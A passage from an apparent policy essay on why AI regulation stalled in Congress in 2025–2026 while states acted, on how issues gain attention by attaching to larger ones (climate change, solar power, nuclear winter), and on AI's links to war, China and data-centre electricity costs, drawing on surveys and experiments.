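Here pᵢ is the share of the speech on topic i. H is 0 if the whole speech is about one topic and 2.944 if all 19 get equal shares. The table shows how much H changes with a topic's share of the speech, allowing for the previous year's diversity, the length of the speech, the country and the party in power.

| Topic | Change in H if the topic's share rose from 0 to 100% | Statistically significant |
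|---|---|---|
| International affairs | −1.044 | Yes |
| Economy | −0.573 | Yes |
| Defence | −0.514 | Yes |
| Government operations | −0.495 | Yes |
| Labour, employment and immigration | +0.227 | No |
| Law, crime and family | +0.527 | Only at the 10% level |
| Education | +1.615 | Yes |
| Science, technology and communications | +3.949 | Yes |

No topic's share ever rises by that much, so a smaller change is easier to picture. The average American speech had an H of 2.116, making it as diverse as a speech divided equally among 8.3 topics. If international affairs took up another 20% of the speech, H would fall by about 0.21, to the equivalent of 6.7 topics.

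Part of this result is arithmetic, because shares of a fixed total always seem to compete. Suppose a speech has eight topics of equal size and a ninth whose size varies. The speech is most diverse when the ninth topic also gets an equal share, or 11%. A small increase from 1% therefore makes the speech more diverse, while any increase from 30% makes it less diverse. In this example the effect is about +2.5 for the small topic and −1.2 for the large one, close to the range in the table, even though the speaker treats the other eight topics equally. Jennings and colleagues deny that the size of the core topics alone explains their result, but their method does not separate the effect of size from other effects.

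Other findings depend on individual countries. The effect of defence disappears when the United States is excluded, and the effect of the economy is no longer significant at the usual level when Denmark is excluded. The effect of international affairs is the most robust. The study provides little evidence about immigration, which the coders grouped with jobs and working conditions. Its results do suggest that a government facing a war or a diplomatic crisis will announce plans on fewer subjects, and that technology tends to appear in speeches that cover more subjects. Announcing a plan takes much less time than passing a law, so competition for legislative time could be stronger than competition for space in speeches.

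### Congress in 2025 and 2026

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced "dozens" of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The total would be higher if it included every bill that mentions AI in passing. These bills were among thousands. The House numbers its bills roughly in order of introduction, and the FRONTIER Act, the later version of the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, is number 9,925. Even if this Congress passed 450 laws, the average for the 1990s and 2000s, that would be fewer than one for every twenty House bills.

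Very little of this AI legislation became law. The clearest success was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A few other provisions passed as part of the annual defence bill. No general law on the safety of advanced AI had passed by late November 2026.

The same Congress spent much of its time on war, money and immigration.

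| Period | Business |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Laken Riley Act, on detaining immigrants accused of theft and other crimes |
| February to early July 2025 | A budget bill combining tax cuts, spending cuts and money for immigration enforcement |
| June 2025 | A Senate vote on limiting military action against Iran |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | A 43-day government shutdown, the longest until then |
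| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | A brief partial shutdown |
| From 14 February 2026 | A lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security, over the conduct of immigration agents |
| Early March 2026 | Votes in both chambers on ending the war with Iran |
| Mid-September to early November 2026 | House recess before the midterm elections |

War-powers votes took little time relative to the attention they received. A 1973 law lets a single senator force a vote on withdrawing American forces, but the debate is short. The budget took by far the most time, and budget disputes often included immigration.

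The two long House absences suggest that a shortage of time alone doesn't explain Congress's inaction on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson kept the House away from Washington for nearly eight weeks around the 2025 shutdown, when members could have been working on other bills. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September 2026 a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the election recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. The House had time to spare, but its leaders weren't willing to use it for AI. Members facing re-election also had good reason to want to be at home campaigning.

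### Three attempts to block state AI laws

The main federal fight over AI has been about preemption, in which a federal law or rule blocks states from regulating a subject. Developers wanted preemption because they would rather follow one set of national rules than fifty sets of state rules.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws first tried to do so through the 2025 budget bill. In May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. The clause passed because it was a few lines in more than a thousand pages about taxes and healthcare, and members were under heavy pressure to vote with their party on the bill.

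Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their contents have to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. By then state officials and child-safety groups had noticed it, and 17 Republican governors had asked the Senate to remove it. The rules for budget bills also let senators propose any number of amendments at the end of debate, so opponents could force a vote without asking the majority leader for time. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and others who had supported the clause voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

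In November, Republicans made a second attempt to pass language that would stop states enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. They gave up in early December, after objections from both parties.

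President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order requires no committee or floor time, but it cannot repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each stage.

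Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers the next year of the dispute. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. By then Colorado had replaced that law with a weaker version, which its legislature passed in May while the Justice Department and the AI company xAI were suing over the original. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had criticised the original law when signing it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it once.

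The third attempt in Congress was the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, which would have paired preemption with federal safety rules. Its June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI, but not those on how people use it, and Trahan's office said that the new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act covers openness about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for a version that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

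Preemption failed twice in bills that Congress was certain to take up anyway. It had a place on the calendar both times and took little effort to draft, so a shortage of time does not explain either defeat.

### What a must-pass bill can carry

Supporters of a small provision can avoid the wait for floor time by attaching it to a must-pass bill. This also makes scrutiny harder, because members have to accept or reject the entire package and may have only a day or two to read it. Reynolds and Hanson (2023) used interviews and text analysis to study the unrelated laws that Congress includes in its large spending bills. They found that members of both parties still get their own proposals into these bills, so this route is open to more than a handful of leaders.

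Congress has passed AI provisions in defence bills before. The defence bill for 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal office to coordinate AI research. The defence bill for 2026, which Congress passed only days after leaders had given up on adding preemption, required the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that could match human abilities in all areas. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the committee provision. Nobody had a reason to fight it, because it cost companies nothing and took no power from the states.

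The defence bill is a good way to pass provisions like these, but not ones that half of Congress strongly opposes, because any serious dispute puts the whole bill at risk. Campaigners for AI safety rules would probably meet the same resistance as the supporters of preemption did.

### What the states managed

While Congress was stuck, three large states passed safety laws for the most powerful AI systems. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier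 AI*, 2026).

State legislatures have some advantages over Congress in finding time for AI risk. They don't vote on wars or treaties, and a federal shutdown barely affects their calendars. If Jennings and colleagues are right that international affairs narrow a government's agenda the most, states avoid the largest source of competition for legislative time.

California passed SB 53 in 2025 despite the Los Angeles fires in January, a budget deficit in the spring, and immigration raids and National Guard troops on its streets in June. Texas is even stronger evidence against the idea that time is the main obstacle. Its legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, but in 2025 it passed a general law on AI, although sponsors had first cut the bill down considerably.

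Party control may matter more than available legislative time. Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois, so their leaders needed no Republican votes. Most state chambers can also pass a bill with a simple majority, while the US Senate usually needs 60 votes. But party control does not guarantee strong AI laws. Democrats also controlled Colorado when it weakened its law, and California's Democratic governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after both chambers had passed it.

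### Delays in Brussels and London

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with different parts taking effect over several years. Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

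Europe had other crises in those years, including the war in Ukraine, energy costs and a trade dispute with the United States, but they probably did not take up time that the AI Act needed. The Act was already law, so keeping to its timetable required no new vote, while postponing it meant passing another law. The immediate reason for postponing it was that the technical standards companies would need to comply were late. The underlying reason was a worry that European firms were falling behind American and Chinese ones, which dozens of business leaders had pressed in an open letter that July. This economic anxiety changed what officials wanted from the law, and lawmakers spent more time on AI as a result.

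In Britain the Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 ministers had still not published a bill. Parliament had time for large bills in that period and passed long laws on employment rights and planning. It also spent several weeks on AI in the spring of 2025, when the House of Lords repeatedly sent back a data bill, seeking more protection for writers and musicians whose work developers use for training. The copyright dispute made ministers wary of starting another, and they also reportedly wanted to avoid diverging from the Trump administration. Foreign affairs may therefore have contributed to the delay because ministers wanted good relations with Washington, with little effect on the parliamentary calendar.

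### Other reasons for federal inaction

Republican leaders cited the legislative calendar in September 2026, during a burst of alarm about AI. Asked about the AI bill they were preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, wondered whether it would get any traction "with everything going on right now". His deputy, John Barrasso, pointed to the short time left and to other priorities. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both remarks, along with several other explanations.

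One obstacle to AI legislation is disagreement, both between and within the parties. Obernolte and Trahan wanted published safety plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" and government power to order shutdowns. All three bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support for a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while many Republicans would accept a federal standard only if it overrode state laws.

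The president's opposition was another obstacle. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a pause would give China the lead. Few Republicans would want to defy both men shortly before an election, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. But Congress, which Trump's party controlled, also did not pass the preemption he wanted, so his opposition can explain the lack of new safety rules but not the lack of any AI law.

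Lobbying is also an incomplete explanation. Technology companies and investors spent heavily on AI policy, and a political fund called Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Campaigners for safety rules had money too, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to a group on their side. If industry money decided the matter, preemption should have passed in 2025. Lobbyists do find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, because a bill has to survive every stage, so each side can block the other.

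Disagreement over the bills best explains why preemption and the safety bills failed, and why the Take It Down Act, which few members opposed, passed the House by 409 to 2 in the middle of the budget fight. Scarce time still mattered, because it made disagreement a greater obstacle. In a year with a lighter schedule, Thune might have given a contested AI bill a week of debate to find out whether a compromise existed. With spending bills overdue and a war under way, leaders had a reason to wait for a bill that was already close to agreement.

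More free time would therefore have helped less than campaigners might hope. Several people at a lunch for Republican senators on the day of Thune's remarks told Roll Call that AI regulation did not come up in any depth, although discussing it would have taken only a few minutes.

### Quiet lawmaking

AI's low salience may sometimes help a bill. When voters are not watching, politicians have little to gain from attacking the other party's proposal and little to lose by agreeing to it. Adler and Wilkerson's book reports that about 80% of the bills passed by the House in the modern era had majority support in both parties, and that most of these received little news coverage. It quotes the former congressman Henry Waxman, who wondered whether an important law still counts as an accomplishment if nobody notices it. On this view, making AI risk a leading election issue could lead the parties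 to take opposite sides on it.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper makes the opposing case in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on company takeovers. Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way when the public is paying little attention, because companies have the expertise and lobbyists to follow technical subjects. Their advantage shrinks when a subject becomes prominent.

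Preemption illustrates Culpepper's argument well. The ten-year ban passed the House while few people knew about it, then lost by 98 votes in the Senate six weeks later. The wider public was still paying little attention to AI, and even a year later congressional staff considered it a minor election issue. The publicity that mattered reached governors, state lawmakers and organised groups, who had the means to read a thousand-page bill and call a senator.

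Low public attention may therefore suit modest measures that no powerful group opposes, such as a steering committee or money for testing. Binding rules on developers are different, since the companies affected will follow the bill closely whether or not anyone else does. Supporters of those rules need at least enough public attention that legislators hear from people other than the companies.

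## How a smaller issue gains attention by joining a larger one

Campaigners who cannot get attention for an issue on its own can try to link it to a larger issue, or host, that already gets plenty. An issue can also gain a host by accident. In Zhu's study, this seems to have happened to the recession when reporters linked it to the war and the budget deficit.

### How joining works

To join a smaller issue to a larger one, advocates argue that their problem makes the larger one worse, or that their solution would ease it. Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes how this happens in government. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political events develop largely separately. Occasionally a disaster or an election opens a "policy window", a short period in which officials are willing to act, and advocates with a proposal ready can attach it to the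 problem officials are focused on. Supporters of public transport in the United States first promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, then as a cure for air pollution when interest in congestion faded, and during the energy crisis of the 1970s as a way to save fuel.

Sociologists have studied how movements do this. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame alignment processes, micromobilization, and movement participation*, identified four ways a movement aligns its frame, or way of understanding an issue, with the views of possible supporters. In frame bridging, the movement reaches people who already agree with it but have not organised. In amplification, it makes a belief that possible supporters already hold more vivid. In extension, it widens its aims to include things they care about more, and in transformation, it persuades them to see the subject in a new way. Joining a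 larger issue is usually extension, and its drawback is that the movement has then promised to work on that issue too.

Once a smaller issue is linked to a larger one, journalists and politicians use it to tell the larger story. In the third week of a drought, a reporter needs a new angle and a senator from a farming state needs a reason to hold a hearing. The smaller issue can provide both. Editors have already set aside space for the larger issue, so the smaller one does not have to win its own.

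Wider coverage brings an issue new allies and draws in new institutions. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed how redefining an issue can change who has power over it. In the 1950s most Americans associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity, and a single joint congressional committee friendly to the industry oversaw it. Opponents redefined it as a safety and environmental issue. That gave other committees, regulators and the courts grounds to get involved, and Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977.

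The new allies also change what the issue means. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) describes how groups that wanted to protect forests, save energy or slow population growth took up global warming in the late 1980s, because each had its own way to reduce emissions. As a result, global warming became more firmly a "green" issue. People could instead have treated it as an engineering problem, which conservatives might have found easier to accept.

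### The summer of 1988

Global warming first gained major attention through its link to a heatwave. In November 1987 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a congressional committee that warming would soon become apparent, but newspapers were covering a severe winter storm and gave him little space. Hansen told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might work better in hot weather, and they scheduled the next one for the summer.

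Hansen testified on 23 June 1988, during a drought and on a day of record heat in Washington, that he had "99% confidence" a long-term warming trend was under way. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming that year as in 1987, and members of Congress introduced about 32 bills on climate. By September, 58% of Americans recalled hearing or reading about the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981.

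The two hearings make a useful comparison because Hansen gave similar warnings seven months apart, and only the second came when a larger issue, the heat, had the public's attention. But he also made a stronger claim in June, and other events had helped prepare the public for it. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer had already taught people that they could damage the atmosphere, and fear of nuclear war, a powerful competitor for attention, was fading. The heat probably triggered a rise in attention that these events had helped prepare.

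In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) called the reaction a "social scare" and argued that people become less receptive to environmental claims as their concern about the dramatic event fades. Media attention to global warming fell once the weather returned to normal, and the winter of 1989 was particularly cold.

Attention to global warming later fell, but according to AIP, coverage after 1988 still fluctuated around a much higher average than in the early 1980s. One probable reason is that *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals, which had carried one or two significant climate articles a year, now carried one almost every week. By the time the drought ended, science reporters had a steady supply of stories that did not depend on the weather. Ungar published his article only four years after the scare, too early to see how long the gain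 would last.

### Why neighbouring issues help each other

Djerf-Pierre found that coverage of different environmental problems rose together on Swedish television, which suggests that issues can gain attention from closely related ones without any dramatic event. This correlation doesn't show that one problem brought the others into the news, because a new environment correspondent or a general rise in public interest would increase coverage of all of them at once. Still, related issues share reporters and experts, so a journalist who has learned about acid rain can easily write about forests, while a war correspondent has less reason to write about either.

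In the 1980s, the biologist George Woodwell and other American activists drew attention to global warming by linking it to the destruction of tropical forests, which already had public sympathy. Carbon dioxide is invisible, but television could show pictures of burning forests. The American Institute of Physics credits the link with helping both causes, although scientists were then far from certain how much deforestation contributed to warming.

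### Adding housing and jobs to climate policy

A smaller issue can gain attention by joining a larger one and still lose support. Researchers have measured support in experiments, most thoroughly for proposals like the Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with economic and social reforms.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. They showed each person three pairs of invented climate packages and asked which package they preferred in each pair. The contents of each package were chosen at random from a list of social policies, economic policies, carbon taxes, energy costs, government spending and party sponsors, so the researchers could estimate how much each item changed the chance that people would choose a package. The table gives the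 main results in percentage points.

| Item in the package | Compared with | Change among all respondents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No economic policy | +12 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | No economic policy | +10 | No clear change |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | No economic policy | +6 | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | No social policy | +11 | No clear change |
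| $15 minimum wage | No social policy | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | No social policy | +8 | Fell |
| Government health insurance | No social policy | +7 | Fell |
| Energy bills up $35 a month | Up $10 | −12 | Fell |
| Energy bills up $55 a month | Up $10 | −21 | Fell |

Every social and economic policy made the climate package more popular overall. But if the effects simply add up, a job guarantee and affordable housing together would do little more than offset the support lost to a $55 rise in monthly energy bills. A second experiment with the same people varied the climate policies. A requirement for clean electricity raised support by 10 to 11 points, as much as most of the social and economic policies did. Campaigners might therefore gain as much support from choosing a popular version of their own policy as from adding a policy on another issue.

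The experiment may also overstate how much support climate policy gains from being joined to a larger issue, because people had to choose one package from each pair. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage but has no interest in the climate will pick the package that includes the wage increase. That choice counts as support for a climate package, though it may reflect only the popularity of the wage increase.

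Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate policies one at a time. In 2021 they randomly divided 2,521 American adults into five groups. One group rated four climate policies, such as a carbon tax, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The other four groups rated the same policies with something added. When nothing was added, liberals' average rating was 0.27 higher than conservatives'.

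| Addition | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

None of the additions raised support. Adding social justice lowered it by 0.05, equivalent to about one person in seven moving one point down the four-point scale, for example from slightly supporting a policy to slightly opposing it. Adding a pause on regulations, a conservative policy, halved the gap between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals' support dropped while conservatives' barely changed. The gap was wider with social justice, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

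The two studies conflict most directly on economic policies, which helped in one and made no difference in the other. The different questions probably explain much of this. Voters choosing between two candidates with rival programmes are like Bergquist's respondents, and an attractive added policy may decide their choice. Voters judging a single bill are more like Marshall's respondents, and an added policy may make no difference to them or give them a reason to object.

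### Climate change as a security threat

Campaigners have also linked climate change to national security, hoping to interest conservatives. Singh and Swanson (2017) tested this approach in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, using 1,053 American adults recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Some read a paragraph about the threat climate change posed to the armed forces, others read about refugees or the scientific evidence, and a control group read nothing. Half of the readers also saw which official body supplied the information.

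The security paragraph did not significantly raise the average importance rating people gave climate policy, which was 7.14 out of 10 in the control group. Participants also ranked climate change against five other global issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. This ranking is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring salience, and none of the paragraphs significantly improved climate change's average position.

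Republicans who read a paragraph with a named source rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group. The drop was largest for the scientific paragraph, so it was not specific to the security argument. Only about 150 people read each version, and only some of them were Republicans, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Other researchers have found that the effect of presenting climate change as a security issue depends on the argument used and who makes it. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) compared three versions of the argument and found the strongest effect for one about energy dependence, which moved Republicans' opinions in a positive direction and Democrats' in a negative one. In the experiment reported in *A Call to Arms for Climate Change* (2020), conservatives expressed more concern when members of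 the armed forces presented climate change as a security problem. Many conservatives trust soldiers, who also know more about security than environmental campaigners do.

All these effects may be smaller in practice. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties, which casts doubt on the idea that messages backfire badly with one party or gain much from being tailored to it.

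### What a good host needs

A smaller issue's link to a larger one has to be credible enough to survive scrutiny. In 1988 some reporters wrongly reported that Hansen was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider worried that the public would dismiss climate science altogether when the next cold, wet season arrived. An exaggerated link can gain more attention at first, but opponents can easily attack it later.

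The larger issue also has to stay in the news long enough for the smaller one to build its own support. One hot summer was enough for global warming because scientists were ready to publish and environmental groups were ready to campaign. An issue with few researchers or organisations behind it would probably need the larger issue to stay in the news for years.

Joining a larger issue is most useful when one policy serves both. The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Those chemicals are also greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming too, by more than people expected at the time. Most of the public didn't know about this benefit, and many confused the two problems, but the treaty helped the climate anyway because any cut in the chemicals served both purposes.

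### Three ways joining fails

An issue that gains attention by joining a larger one can lose it when the larger issue fades. In the 1970s, supporters of solar power tied their cause to the oil crisis, and President Carter had solar panels installed on the White House roof in 1979. Oil became cheaper from 1981, and its price more than halved in early 1986. Congress let the tax credits for home solar systems expire at the end of 1985, sales collapsed, and workers took down the White House panels the following year. President Reagan's dislike of energy subsidies contributed, but cheap oil had removed the main argument for the subsidies. The case for solar power as a way to limit global warming was as strong as before, but most people had not supported it for that reason.

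The smaller issue can also become politically divisive because the larger one is. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists announced that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". They openly hoped to strengthen the movement for disarmament. The link between the issues was direct and the coverage was intense, but from the beginning people judged the science according to their opinions of nuclear weapons, and the Reagan administration scorned its critics. Computer models of the atmosphere became a partisan subject five years before Hansen relied on them in his testimony.

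Linking an issue to a larger one can divide people even when the larger one seems neutral. Chu and Yang (2020) found in *Their Economy and Our Health* that presenting climate change as a threat to public health divided liberals and conservatives more than presenting it as a threat to the economy.

When a smaller issue joins a larger one, governments may adopt a policy that solves only the larger problem. In the 2000s American politicians linked climate change to dependence on foreign oil, and in 2007 Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which greatly increased the amount of biofuel that companies had to blend into petrol and diesel. Fuel from new ethanol plants had to produce at least 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol, but the law exempted plants already operating or under construction. Ethanol, nearly all of it from maize, now makes up about a tenth of American petrol.

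Researchers disagree about whether this helped the climate. In 2022 Tyler Lark of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues estimated that maize ethanol produced under the policy caused at least as much greenhouse gas as petrol, and probably 24% more, once they counted the extra land farmers had ploughed. Researchers at the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory estimated that ethanol's emissions were well below petrol's. If Lark's team is right, the policy replaced some oil but made global warming slightly worse. The policy also gave maize growers a guaranteed market, and they have defended it ever since.

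## AI joined to war, living costs, immigration and culture disputes

Living costs brought AI more attention in 2026 than any other larger issue it became part of. Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on advertisements about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the resulting policies dealt with electricity bills and water rather than how companies build or control AI. Military AI is more closely related to AI risk, but it barely showed up in the polls.

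### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

War raises the question of what armed forces should not use AI for. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly disagreed over this. Until then, Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military work, according to the German broadcaster DW. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that Anthropic insisted Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

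| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms for AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel strike Iran |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
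| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a separate designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the Pentagon acted illegally |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the separate designation by two votes to one |

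The dates of the contract dispute come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) covers the April decision.

The courts reached opposite conclusions about two designations made under different laws. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The appeals court found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a security risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) called the September ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic was still considering its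 options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. By June the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other systems, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it a customer without establishing a rule against either use. The judges decided whether the government could exclude a supplier and left open whether armed forces should use autonomous weapons. The dispute also had little to do with people losing control of very capable systems, since both of Anthropic's limits concern what a government might do with a system that works as intended.

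It is hard to find any effect of the dispute on the public agenda. Anthropic's deadline expired the day before the first strikes on Iran, so news of the dispute had to compete with a new war. When Gallup asked people to name the most important problem, the share who named technology showed no clear rise in March or April. People alarmed by the dispute may also have answered "the government", because they saw the danger as a government demanding unlimited use of Anthropic's AI.

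### Fake images and rivalry with China

The war also exposed people directly to AI through fake images and videos of the fighting. A Pew Research Center newsletter said these made it even harder to follow events in Iran and Israel. It cited a survey in which 66% of Americans were highly concerned that AI would misinform people, but the survey dates from 2024, so it cannot show that the war increased the concern. The newsletter also mentioned that YouTube had extended its tool for detecting AI fakes to a trial group of officials, candidates and journalists. That policy applies only to YouTube and addresses only deception.

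The link between AI and China has more influence on policy. Supporters of rapid development argue that the United States must stay ahead of China for its security, which makes any delay look dangerous. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) argues that national security will depend on data centres and warns that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Concern about China therefore conflicts with concern about living costs, because people who want to beat China need the data centres that people worried about their bills want to stop.

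The argument about China does not seem to persuade the public. Rainey Center, a policy research group, found that voters increasingly put local concerns ahead of geopolitical ones on data centres. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the share expecting AI to harm America's position in competing with China was 38 percentage points higher than the share expecting it to help. Politicians may still use the argument effectively among themselves, as Speaker Johnson did when rejecting a pause.

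### Whether security favours restraint or speed

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, found that people who saw greater risks from AI tended to support military AI more. The researchers had predicted otherwise before collecting their data. One possible explanation they give is the security dilemma, in which each country arms itself because it fears that others will. Another is that people who rate AI as risky may mean that it is powerful. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that warnings about AI would increase support for military use.

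Security arguments for restraint seem more promising when the threat is not a rival state. If terrorists might use a model to design a biological weapon, testing the model before release makes the country safer whatever China does. The plan by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced systems fits this argument. But the same test looks like a delay to people who worry that China will have the better model. The Trump administration mostly described AI as a contest with China, so its security argument favoured speed.

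### Data centres and electricity bills

The claim connecting AI to living costs is that data centres use so much electricity that they raise household bills. The evidence varies by region. The independent market monitor for the grid serving Pennsylvania and a dozen other states has blamed data centres for billions of dollars in extra costs. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew fastest had generally seen smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the network. The study covered years before most of the current data centre construction.

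Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, made data centres an issue in her campaign for a closely fought congressional seat in Pennsylvania. Her advertisement recalled companies that had "taken what they wanted" and left local people to clean up, then added, "Now it's data centres." Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, writes that the message connected fears about jobs and technology companies with local worries about utility bills. Cognetti beat the Republican incumbent, Rob Bresnahan.

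Both parties campaigned this way. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, promoted a $20 billion Amazon project in 2025, then announced strict conditions for developers in August 2026. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, promised to stop new construction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that politicians of both parties around the country had reversed their positions within months.

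ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, which implies that they spent at least $285 million. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts Democratic-aligned spending on advertisements against data centres at $140 million, perhaps because it used a narrower definition. Both sums are very large for a subject that pollsters had barely asked about two years earlier.

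Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted from 24 to 27 September, found that 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Other surveys also found more opposition than support.

| Survey | When | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, national | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Gallup, national | Published May 2026 | About 70% |
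| Annenberg, national | June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Quinnipiac, Pennsylvania voters | February 2026 | 68% |
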